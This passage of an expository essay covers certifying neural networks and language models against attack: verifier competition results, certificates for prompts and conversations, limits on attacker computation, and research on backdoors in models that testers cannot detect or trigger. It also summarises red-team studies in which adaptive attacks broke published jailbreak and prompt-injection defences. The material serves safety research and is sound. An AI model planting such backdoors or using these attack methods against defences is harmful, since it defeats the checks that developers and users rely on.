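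They then computed that optimum for networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, which took more than 22 years of processor time. The optimum was only slightly better than the bound from a fast existing method. The smallest change that let an attack succeed was still 1.5 to 5 times the largest change that the fast method could certify. For changes between those two sizes, neither the attack nor the relaxation could determine whether the network was safe.

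The limit doesn't apply to methods that branch or that relax several units together, and later verifiers do both. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still propagates linear bounds, but it also adjusts their slopes by gradient ascent, branches on unstable units and adds *cutting planes*. A cutting plane is an inequality that holds in every real run of the network but fails at some points of the relaxed version. In the example, h₂ ≤ x₁ is a cutting plane because x₂ is never negative. This inequality gives y ≤ x₁ − (x₁ + x₂ + 1) = −x₂ − 1, which proves safety without any branching. A layer-wise method misses it because it uses only the difference x₁ − x₂, not the two inputs separately.

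### What verifiers solved in 2026

Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers run all the programs on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. The organisers accept a claim of safety unless another program finds a valid counterexample.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%, with 1,982 proofs of safety and 1,182 bad inputs. A program called Vibecheck, which its developers created with the coding agent Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108. The competition has grown quickly. Its main track had 24 sets of problems in 2026, up from 16 the year before, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

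The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the 2026 sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Random 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
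| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard its problems are. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, though in some of its problems the attacker may change only one pixel. The transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller and have only two or three layers, and the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, a single step of brightness. Yet more than a third of their problems remained unsolved. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products poorly.

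The 61.5% is the share solved among the more difficult images, because the benchmark's designers had removed those that were easy to verify or attack. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. This benchmark may not expose a verifier that wrongly declares networks safe, because nearly all the known counterexamples are gone.

The formula networks use much the same construction as the hardness proofs, with half of the formulas satisfiable and half not, and four programs solved all of them. This complicates the argument from trained networks, because it shows that contrived networks can be easier than trained ones, at least up to 100 variables. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but have more unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN still solved all of the benchmark's 120 problems, while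 PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 78%. The structure that helps a verifier therefore depends partly on how the weights represent a function, and it can differ between two networks with identical behaviour.

Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its calculations. Ladner and colleagues point out that whether an input very close to the boundary is safe or unsafe can depend on the details of the arithmetic. Rounding is less likely to invalidate a proof with a comfortable margin, such as the −1 in the example, than one with a tiny margin.

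### Building networks that are easier to certify

A developer can make verification part of training. In interval-bound training, each step computes the range of outputs that the network could produce for inputs near a training example, and adjusts the weights so that even the worst output in that range is correct. This tends to produce tight bounds and fewer unstable ReLUs, but somewhat lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for recent networks of this type, trained on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10. One network classified 83.5% of unmodified images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% of the images as both correct and robust when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider version of the first network classified 85.4% correctly, but α,β-CROWN certified only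 60.3% of the images and ran out of time on 14.3%, despite a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Salman and colleagues also describe exact verification as fast on networks trained with a relaxation and much slower on normally trained ones, so ordinary training evidently doesn't provide all the structure that makes verification fast.

Other developers limit how fast any output can change with the input, which gives a certificate for all inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that, for transformers, this limit reduces accuracy and certifies only very small changes.

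*Randomised smoothing* can certify an answer without analysing the network. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the majority answer. Suppose the noise independently hides each word with probability 0.9, and a text classifier labels 65% of the noisy copies of a prompt "harmful". If an attacker replaces one word, the noise hides the replacement in 90% of copies, which are then the same as they would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore change at most 10% of the votes, and "harmful" still wins with at least 55%. Replacing two words could change up to 19% of the votes, so the guarantee fails. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method of this type, RanMASK, and another, SmoothLLM, that randomly changes characters. The certificate applies to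 the majority vote, not to the original network, and has a small chance of being wrong because the system estimates the vote shares from a sample. The classifier must also recognise harm from the few words it can still see.

### Certificates for prompts

For an image model, a natural set of inputs to verify is all the small changes to a given picture. An attacker writing prompts has no reason to stay close to any particular one, so a language model needs a different kind of set. Nobody can try every prompt, so a practical verifier has to use some structure in the prompts or the model. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), people verifying large networks usually settle for methods that are sound but incomplete.

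Erase-and-check, a method for certified detection of harmful prompts, uses structure in the prompts. It defends against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request to get it past a filter. If the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end, the defender runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 versions left after erasing the last token, the last two, and so on. One of these 21 versions is the original request. If the filter recognises the original request as harmful, the defender will catch the attack whatever tokens the attacker added.

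This guarantee is universal, and its proof is only a few lines long. But the number of versions to check rises steeply if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere, since there are more than 10^20 ways to erase 20 tokens from a prompt of 100. Checking many versions also gives the filter more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. And the guarantee covers only requests that the filter already recognises, so an attacker can reword a request until the filter misses it without violating the guarantee.

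Feng and Stiller look for structure in the model instead. An attention head gives each position i in the prompt a positive weight bᵢ and a value vᵢ, and returns the weighted mean A/B, where A is the sum of all bᵢvᵢ and B is the sum of all bᵢ. In their tractable class, only the final layer has a head that attends to the whole prompt. In earlier layers, each position receives information only from itself and a few positions just before it, so bᵢ and vᵢ depend on at most R consecutive tokens. The model then chooses between two output tokens, and produces the forbidden one if c + A/B is positive for a constant c.

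Since B is positive, multiplying by it doesn't change the sign, and the condition becomes

b₁(v₁ + c) + b₂(v₂ + c) + … + b_N(v_N + c) > 0.

Each position now contributes one number that depends on only a few neighbouring tokens. An algorithm can find the largest sum by moving through the prompt from left to right. For each combination of the last R − 1 tokens, it keeps only the largest total so far, because any continuation adds the same amount to two beginnings that share those tokens. If the largest sum is zero or less, no prompt produces the forbidden token.

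Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, R is 3 and the prompt has 1,000 tokens. There are 2^1000 prompts, but only four combinations of the last two tokens, each with two possible continuations. The algorithm needs about 8,000 additions. The attention weights also depend on how the prompt ends, so the algorithm repeats the calculation for each of the eight possible endings.

The running time is polynomial if the vocabulary is fixed and R grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length, but it can still be impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and R = 3, there are 10^10 combinations to track, and extending them all by one token takes 10^15 additions at every position.

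A second head in the final layer makes exact certification coNP-complete. The condition becomes c + A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂ > 0, and clearing the fractions produces products such as A₁B₂, in which every token can interact with every other. However, the hard instances may depend on extremely small differences between the two outputs. If the outputs always differ by a reasonable margin, certification again takes polynomial time for any fixed number of heads.

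Such a margin does not help with two global layers, even if each has only one head. The first global layer can give every position a summary of the whole prompt, so contributions in the second layer can depend on more than a few neighbouring tokens. Feng and Stiller prove coNP-completeness by a reduction from MAX-CUT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph's nodes can be split into two groups with at least a given number of edges between them. The prompt assigns each node to a group. The first layer computes two summaries for each possible edge, and the second combines them and compares the result with the threshold.

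Deployed language models fall well outside the tractable class because they have many global layers with many heads each, further processing after attention, and a choice of many output tokens. But the hard two-layer models have a graph written into their weights, so the theorem leaves open whether trained models with two global layers are hard to certify. It shows only that a verifier would need to use information about their weights as well as their architecture.

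### Certificates for conversations

A certificate for a single prompt weakens quickly over a conversation. Let p be the lowest probability that the model remains safe for one more turn, across all safe conversation states and possible attacker messages. The probability of remaining safe for k turns is then at least p^k. Liu and colleagues give the example of p = 0.95, for which this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns, about 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50. To guarantee a 90% probability of remaining safe for 20 turns, p would have to be about 0.995.

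The bound p^k cannot be improved without further assumptions, since it is exact when each turn is safe with probability p independently of the others. Liu and colleagues therefore assume a property called *safety persistence*. They represent the state of a conversation by an embedding, a list of numbers computed from the dialogue so far, and measure its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system has (α, β)-persistence if, for every safe state and every allowed message, the next state has a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping at least a fraction 1 − α of that distance. With α = 0.1, for example, a distance of 10 can shrink to no less than 9. The system then remains safe for k turns with probability at least β^k.

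By Liu and colleagues' own definitions, this is never an improvement on p^k, though they present it as one when β is greater than p. The event that defines β includes remaining safe. If that event has probability at least β in every state, then remaining safe does too, so p is at least β. They report β = 0.79 and p = 0.78 for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, but β can exceed p only through errors in the estimates.

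Their other idea, which is sounder, is to group similar states into clusters and bound turns within each cluster separately from moves between clusters. If a conversation rarely changes cluster, most of its turns may get a better bound than the worst one overall. Combining both ideas gives a reported bound of 0.55 for GPT-4o after five turns, compared with 0.44 from p^k. For LLaMA-2, the bound is 0.36 after five turns and 0.02 after 20. When Liu and colleagues attacked LLaMA-2 with gradually escalating messages, 22% of the 20-turn conversations remained safe. This is consistent with the bound, but a guarantee of 2% is of little use to a developer.

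These figures are not strict certificates, because the theorems require the worst case over all safe states and all allowed messages, and Liu and colleagues estimated the parameters by sampling. They found the clusters from 500 safe conversations and used 100 samples for each.

Even with exact parameters, the attacker may send only messages within five character edits of a given reference message. This limit allows changing "how" to "hwo" but not rewriting a request as a scene in a novel. Liu and colleagues state that the formal guarantee does not cover Crescendo, an attack that moves step by step from harmless questions to harmful ones.

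### Inputs outside the declared set

Attackers can use inputs outside the declared set. Certifying an image classifier against changes of 1/255 rules out attacks by faint noise, but a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by much more. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, the designers generated paraphrases of each sentence, converted them to lists of 30 numbers, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box containing those lists. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The box also contains points that correspond to no sentence, so some of the 662 bad inputs that α,β-CROWN found may be impossible to produce by typing a sentence. And any proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

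The assumption that attackers don't choose the network can also fail, and then the worst case over networks matters. For example, a company that downloads weights from a stranger may receive a network that somebody built to be hard to inspect, perhaps with one of the hidden backdoors mentioned earlier.

The evidence that trained networks may not be worst cases is strongest for systems with few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers, and the properties cover wide ranges of them, not just small neighbourhoods of particular examples. Another set of problems in the competition involves checking whether controllers with two to six inputs satisfy a safety property in every state within stated limits. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 of these problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. Engineers can specify in advance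 which speeds and angles an aircraft may encounter, but the messages an attacker might send to a chat model go far beyond a few character edits or a 20-token suffix.

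## Why only affordable attacks may count

A certificate that covers every message an attacker could send also covers messages that no attacker would ever find. Cryptographers accept a weaker guarantee. Someone who intercepts an encrypted file can read it by trying every key, so an exploit exists and the claim ∀x C(x) = 0 is false. People trust encryption anyway because a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and testing them all at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

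Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) propose a similar standard for machine learning in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They observe that research on certified robustness assumes an attacker who finds every successful input that exists, and suggest certifying against attackers with limited computing power instead. Some defences that fail the stricter test might pass this one.

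### Three kinds of limit

A limit on *circuit size* requires the attacker's strategy to be a circuit of at most s gates that takes the conversation so far and returns the next message. This restricts the complexity of the finished strategy but not the work of finding it. A limit on *running time* includes that work, because the attacker starts with a description of the model and has to produce an exploit within t steps. A limit on *queries* restricts only how many messages the attacker sends to the model, not how much computation happens in between.

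For a single prompt and a fixed model, a limit on circuit size changes almost nothing. A circuit of roughly 17,000 gates can print a 1,000-token prompt. If an exploit exists, so does a small circuit that prints it, even if nobody could find that circuit. A limit on running time has the same loophole, because a program can also have the prompt built in.

Cryptographers close this loophole by fixing the attacker first and drawing a key at random afterwards. They then claim that every attacker of size s has only a tiny chance of success, averaged over the keys. The security game of Garg and colleagues also fixes the attacker before the random draw. A challenger trains a classifier h, draws a fresh example x with label y, and gives both to the attacker, who may query h and draw further examples. The attacker wins by changing at most b bits of x so that h returns a wrong label without flagging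 the input as tampered with. The classifier is *computationally robust* with risk R if every polynomial-size attacker wins with probability at most R plus a negligible amount, which shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. An attacker can refute a claim of robustness by playing the game and winning noticeably more often than R, but there is no equally quick way to confirm it.

A limit on queries can give a guarantee without any unproved assumption. Suppose a model releases a secret only to someone who types a random 40-bit password, and the operator allows 1,000 attempts. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power succeeds with probability at most 1,000/2^40, or about one in a billion. But the operator has to enforce the limit across all of the attacker's accounts, and it gives no protection once the attacker has a copy of the whole system.

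### What the limit does to a conversation

The unbounded game against an opponent is PSPACE-complete, and a winning strategy for it may be exponentially large. Suppose instead that the attacker's strategy has to be a circuit S with at most s gates, where s is polynomial in the size of the game. The claim that the attacker can win is then

∃S ∀y₁…yₖ W(S, y₁, …, yₖ) = 1,

where W plays S against the replies y₁ to yₖ and asks the judge for a verdict. The opponent can choose all the replies in advance, because S is deterministic and its messages are therefore predictable. W runs in polynomial time, since it only has to evaluate S once per turn. The k alternating rounds have become one ∃ followed by one ∀, so the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ. It is also complete for Σ₂ᵖ, because any formula ∃x∀y φ(x, y) is a game with one message and one reply, and a small circuit can print x.

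Limiting the attacker's computation can change who wins. Suppose the opponent sends a 2,048-bit number, and the attacker must reply with a factor other than 1 and the number itself. If the number is prime, the attacker wins automatically. The judge can quickly test whether the number is prime and check the division. Every composite number has a suitable factor, so an attacker without limits can win by looking up the answer in a table of up to 2^2048 entries, which lists 3 for 15, 7 for 77, and so on. No small conventional circuit is known that can find these factors. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, the attacker wins the unbounded game but loses the bounded one.

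When the replies come from a sampler, a machine can guess S and then ask a counting oracle whether S succeeds on more than the permitted share of random tapes. This lowers the problem's complexity from PSPACE to NP^PP, the same class Littman and colleagues found for plans of polynomial size. They limited plans to that size because nobody can write down a larger one, so whether a larger one exists is "simply not very important".

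If the success rates also leave a wide gap around the threshold, a checker can test S in a few hundred fresh conversations, and the problem falls further, to promise-MA. A gap does not lower the complexity when strategies may be of any size. The table shows the complexity of deciding whether an exploit exists over polynomially many turns. In each case the problem is complete for the class given.

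| Replies come from | Strategy of any size | Strategy circuit of polynomial size |
|---|---|---|
| A known deterministic model | NP | NP |
| Sampling, with an exact threshold | PSPACE | NP^PP |
| Sampling, with a wide gap around the threshold | PSPACE | promise-MA |
| An opponent | PSPACE | Σ₂ᵖ |

### Would small strategies always be enough?

If every winnable game had a winning strategy of polynomial size, the limit would make no difference. A QBF would then be true exactly when ∃S∀y W(S, y) = 1, and PSPACE would equal Σ₂ᵖ. Because PSPACE is closed under complement, it would also equal Π₂ᵖ, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most theorists don't believe the hierarchy collapses, so they should expect some winnable games to have no polynomial-size winning strategy.

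Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had used the same idea for shorter games. *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds* (Tell, 2025) presents their theorem as a game in which one player sends a challenge y and the other has to answer with a suitable z. The claim that every challenge has an answer is ∀y∃z V(y, z). If small circuits could solve satisfiability, a small circuit D could find a suitable z for each y, one bit at a time, and the claim would become ∃D∀y V(y, D(y)). This would turn a Π₂ᵖ claim into a Σ₂ᵖ claim, so the hierarchy would again collapse to its second level.

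In the filter example, y is a prompt and z is a filter setting that makes the prompt safe. If satisfiability had small circuits and every prompt had a safe setting, one small program could choose a safe setting for each prompt as it arrived. The developer could install that program before the attack, even if no single setting worked for every prompt.

Tell's notes also state the stronger result that if circuits of some fixed polynomial size could decide every problem in PSPACE, then PSPACE would equal MA. The proof replaces the prover in an interactive proof with a guessed circuit, which a randomized checker then queries.

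Some restricted games do have simple strategies. *Π₂ᵖ vs PSpace Dichotomy for the Quantified Constraint Satisfaction Problem* (2024) considers quantified formulas built from a fixed list of permitted constraints on variables with finitely many values. For each list, either the problem is PSPACE-complete or the universal player, whenever they can win, needs only polynomially many sequences of moves to defeat every opposing strategy. In the second case, the problem is in Π₂ᵖ even with no limit on the players.

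### The certifier still has to prove a "for all"

Certifying a system against small strategies requires a proof that every small circuit S fails against some sequence of replies y, or ∀S∃y W(S, y) = 0. A circuit with 1,000 gates and 20 inputs takes about 24,000 bits to describe, so there may be up to 2^24,000 candidates. The size limit moves certification from PSPACE to Π₂ᵖ, which is still far beyond any known efficient method.

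It also restores some of the asymmetry between attack and certification that the unbounded game lacked. An exploit is short again, because the attacker can send S to the developer. Repeated runs can confirm that S works against a sampler, but checking it against an opponent is harder. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) treats this check as a separate task. Once a strategy fixes how each existential variable depends on the universal ones, the prover must still show that a formula holds under every assignment, which is a coNP claim.

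Cryptographers handle "for all attackers" with reductions. They show that any successful attacker could be turned into a program that solves a problem such as factoring large numbers, so one short proof covers every attacker. The conclusion depends on the unproved assumption that no efficient program for that problem exists. The method also requires a system built around the problem. An ordinary chatbot isn't built that way, so breaking it wouldn't help anyone factor large numbers.

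### Signed inputs

Garg and colleagues construct a classifier for which this kind of proof works. They begin with a classifier h that is wrong with probability α and that an attacker can often fool by changing b bits. The data source attaches a digital signature to each input. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The new classifier checks the signature first, flags the input as tampered with if the signature is invalid, and otherwise returns h's answer.

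An attacker who changes the input now needs a new signature, which they can't produce without the private key. They might try to substitute their own public key, since the public key comes with the input. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than the attacker is allowed.

An efficient attacker then succeeds with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. An unbounded attacker can find a change that fools h and try every possible signature until one is valid, so it succeeds at least as often as against h alone. It needs to change only the original b bits and a short signature. A strict certificate is therefore impossible for many inputs, although no efficient attacker can exploit them. In a second construction, the classifier must choose between two labels and may not flag anything. Its error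 rate is almost zero against efficient attackers and about one half against unbounded ones.

This protection requires computationally hard problems. Garg and colleagues prove that if efficient attackers do noticeably worse than unbounded ones, and examples are easy to generate, then it is also easy to generate satisfiable formulas whose solutions no efficient algorithm can find. NP-completeness alone doesn't guarantee that such formulas are easy to generate, because it concerns only the hardest instances.

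A signature shows where an input came from, but not whether it is harmless. It could stop someone from altering a document between a company's database and its model. But if the attacker is the customer typing the prompt, a system that signs every customer's messages will sign the attack too.

### Hardness can also stop the developer

Developers have limited resources too. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) considers several reasons why classifiers are so easy to fool. There may be no robust classifier, or finding one may take too much data. There may also be enough data, but finding a robust classifier from it may take too much computation. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues construct a task of this last kind in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018).

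In their task, a learner has to distinguish truly random strings from the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. This is easy with a secret key, the factors of a large number. An extra bit at the start of each string shows which kind it is, so a learner can score perfectly by reading that bit. But the attacker can change it, and a learner without the key can then do little better than guess. A robust classifier exists, since someone with the key could write it down, but no polynomial-time learner can find it if a standard assumption related to factoring holds.

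Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, point out that the efficient classifier in this example works only if the attacker changes a constant number of bits, because it must try every set of bits the attacker might have changed. With error-correcting codes, they built a task whose efficient classifier tolerates changes to an eighth of the bits. Their construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. They also built tasks for which robust classifiers exist but are all too slow to run.

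Degwekar and colleagues doubt that natural tasks are like this. They prove that if an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, the task yields a one-way function. If the task has certain further properties, it also yields a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if classifying images did so, and they suggest that where a robust image classifier exists, researchers may not have found the right training method yet. But their definition of "hard to learn" requires a single efficient attacker who defeats every learner. A natural task could be hard in a weaker sense that their theorem doesn't cover.

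### Backdoors that a limited tester cannot find

If a red team spends as much as any likely attacker and finds nothing, that seems to be good evidence that the model meets the affordability standard. This inference assumes that attackers know no more than the testers. A *backdoor* violates that assumption because it is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key control the model's output.

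*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that testers cannot detect by sending inputs and reading outputs. Someone with a secret key can slightly modify any input to get the output they want, but no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

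The other result covers testers who also have the weights and the training data. It applies to two methods for training networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof for one method assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard, and the proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a group of fully connected nodes hidden in a random graph.

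Suppose a training method with such a backdoor normally produces perfectly robust classifiers. A malicious trainer could then produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust ones, even though every input has a successful attack close to it. Any efficient certifier that accepts the robust classifiers will therefore also accept the backdoored one.

Draguns and colleagues obtained a related result for language models in 2024. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes their backdoors as *unelicitable*, meaning that no polynomial-time tester can trigger them, even with full access to the weights. They are not fully undetectable, since a tester who cannot trigger one might still notice something suspicious in the weights.

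If attacks are limited only by circuit size, a backdoored model is unsafe, because the key is short enough for a small circuit to contain it and carry out the attack. The model looks safe only to people who would first have to find the key. A threat model therefore has to specify what attackers know as well as what computing resources they have.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the 2022 work never established how well attackers can do without the key. Against the backdoor based on lattice problems, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than someone who has it. Their own construction covers a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the input, and whose later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. With the key, the trainer can find, for any input, a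 different one that produces unusually similar output. They prove that no efficient attacker can find such pairs without the key, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely do better than guess whether one of these networks has a backdoor. Honestly trained networks of the same class also contain such pairs, but nobody knows where they are. The trainer of a backdoored network does know, and inspecting the weights can't reveal whether a trainer has that knowledge.

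### What defenders can still do

The danger from cryptographic backdoors depends on how the attacker gets access to the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. These attackers can install a backdoor only if the training procedure learns the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with the same procedure and as many labelled examples can therefore learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor either.

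Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret key was simple, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard. The defender needs examples of triggers, which may be difficult to obtain. The theorem doesn't cover detecting or removing a backdoor, and it doesn't apply when the supplier sets the weights directly or manipulates the randomness of training, as the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues and Draguns and colleagues require.

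Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender the easier task of deciding whether a particular input is a trigger. The attacker chooses a normal function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and then changes the function's output on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the normal function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which.

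If ε is small enough, a defender with unlimited computing power errs with probability proportional to ε times the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a billion, this probability is on the order of one in a million. An efficient defence exists for any type of function that is efficiently learnable. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for polynomial-size circuits in general, so here the defender loses because its own resources are limited.

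A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers up to some limit and then starts again from zero. Suppose the program uses the digits 0 to 9 and a backdoor makes it answer 7 + 5 incorrectly. The user can pick a random digit, say 4, and ask for 7 + 4, which gives 1, and 5 − 4, which also gives 1. Adding the two results gives 2, the correct last digit of 12, and the program never receives 7 + 5. Repeating this with other random digits and taking the majority answer corrects occasional errors.

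The method works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to data whose true labels lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain Boolean functions. It's hard to see how anyone would split a request for a fake news story into random requests in the same way.

### When attacks become cheaper

An attacker who pays c for each attempt and succeeds with probability p spends c/p on average to succeed once. Suppose an exploit takes 100,000 attempts at $1 each, or $100,000 in total. If a cheaper AI model can write and test each prompt for one cent, the cost falls to $1,000. If it also chooses prompts well enough to need only a tenth as many attempts, the cost falls to $100. A certificate that the target model is secure against attackers with $50,000 would have been correct at first but wrong later, although nobody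 had changed that model.

Encryption can withstand cheaper computing because each extra bit in the key doubles the work of trying every key. If computing becomes a million times cheaper, the designer can compensate by adding about 20 bits. A better algorithm is more dangerous, since it may make the search unnecessary. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had compromised no standardised cryptographic primitive and that nobody expected them to. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would end that record, whether a person or an AI system discovered it.

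No known setting of an ordinary chat model doubles the attacker's work while adding little to the developer's. When Feng and Stiller planted secrets in language models, longer searches recovered some that shorter searches had missed.

Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 verification competition, settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner after two months of development with an AI coding agent. Verifiers can also serve as attack programs, so this result is one measure of how AI can help build search tools. We can't tell from the scores how long the work would have taken without the agent.

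Query limits hold up better in some cases. If a password is truly random, no amount of intelligence improves the guesses, so the bound of one in a billion for 1,000 attempts still holds. But a more capable attacker may need fewer attempts to find the weak points in a human-written filter for harmful prompts.

The developer's ability to respond also matters. A company that hosts its own model can test it again as attacks become cheaper, and withdraw it if necessary. Once a company has released the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a certificate for those weights has to cover attackers in later years, who will have cheaper computing and better search programs.

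## What a failed search shows

If a red team attacks a model for a month and finds no exploit, that is stronger evidence that attackers with limited resources won't find one than that none exists (∀x C(x) = 0). Researchers can measure how strong this evidence is in two ways. They can send a stronger red team against a system that has already passed a test, or they can choose a set of prompts small enough to try in full and calculate what a partial test would have missed.

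### Twelve defences that had passed their tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of these had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. Some guard against *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to get forbidden output, and others against *prompt injections*, in which a third party plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a calendar entry. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate detector, and two rely on a check kept secret from the attacker.

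The developers had mostly tested their defences with fixed lists of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs on small budgets. Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned an attack for each defence. They used four kinds of attack: gradient descent, which uses the model's internal values; reinforcement learning, which trains a second model to attack; automated search, in which a language model revises earlier attempts; and attacks written by people. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers had broken a series of published defences for image classifiers in much the same way.

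The table gives, for two of the models, the percentage of up to 80 prompt-injection scenarios in which an attack succeeded. The fixed attack is a standard template supplied with the benchmark, and the search could make up to 800 attempts per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
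| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences and ran the fixed attack would have seen a perfect score, but not because of the defence. The search shows that some of them do help. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it, lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. On Gemini, the detector PIGuard limited the search's success rate to 71%, but the system completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

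The developers had mostly tested their defences against a list of attacks, and some had trained their defence on similar attacks. Each success by Nasr and colleagues shows that one defence d is unsafe, but it does not refute ∃d∀a. Refuting that would take a successful attack a for each possible d, and the researchers tested only 12, picked to cover a range of techniques.

They also left out "plan-then-execute" defences, against which their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. In these systems, the agent chooses its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text, so planted instructions cannot add an action. This argument covers all attacks at once, like the argument for the payment tool with a $100 limit. It works only for tasks that the agent can plan without reading the text first.

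In ∃d∀a, the attacker chooses the attack a after seeing the defence d, so testers who don't know how a defence works check a weaker claim. The defence MELON runs the model a second time with a secret substitute for the user's request and compares the actions in the two runs. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, and in 95% when the attacking model had a full description of it.

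The competition and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios, which gives a direct measure of how often a serious search fails when an exploit exists. The participants collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%). In the other nine, a red team relying on the search would have reported up to 800 failed attempts against a system that people could break. The best participant to attempt all 29 succeeded in about 75%, so a single skilled tester would have missed several too. Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario and think that repeated runs could do much better.

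Most individual attempts by people failed. Only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against one configuration of GPT-5 Mini defended by prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. At that rate, if attempts were independent, a team that made 100 of them would have found no successful attack about 82% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

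### What a clean sample rules out

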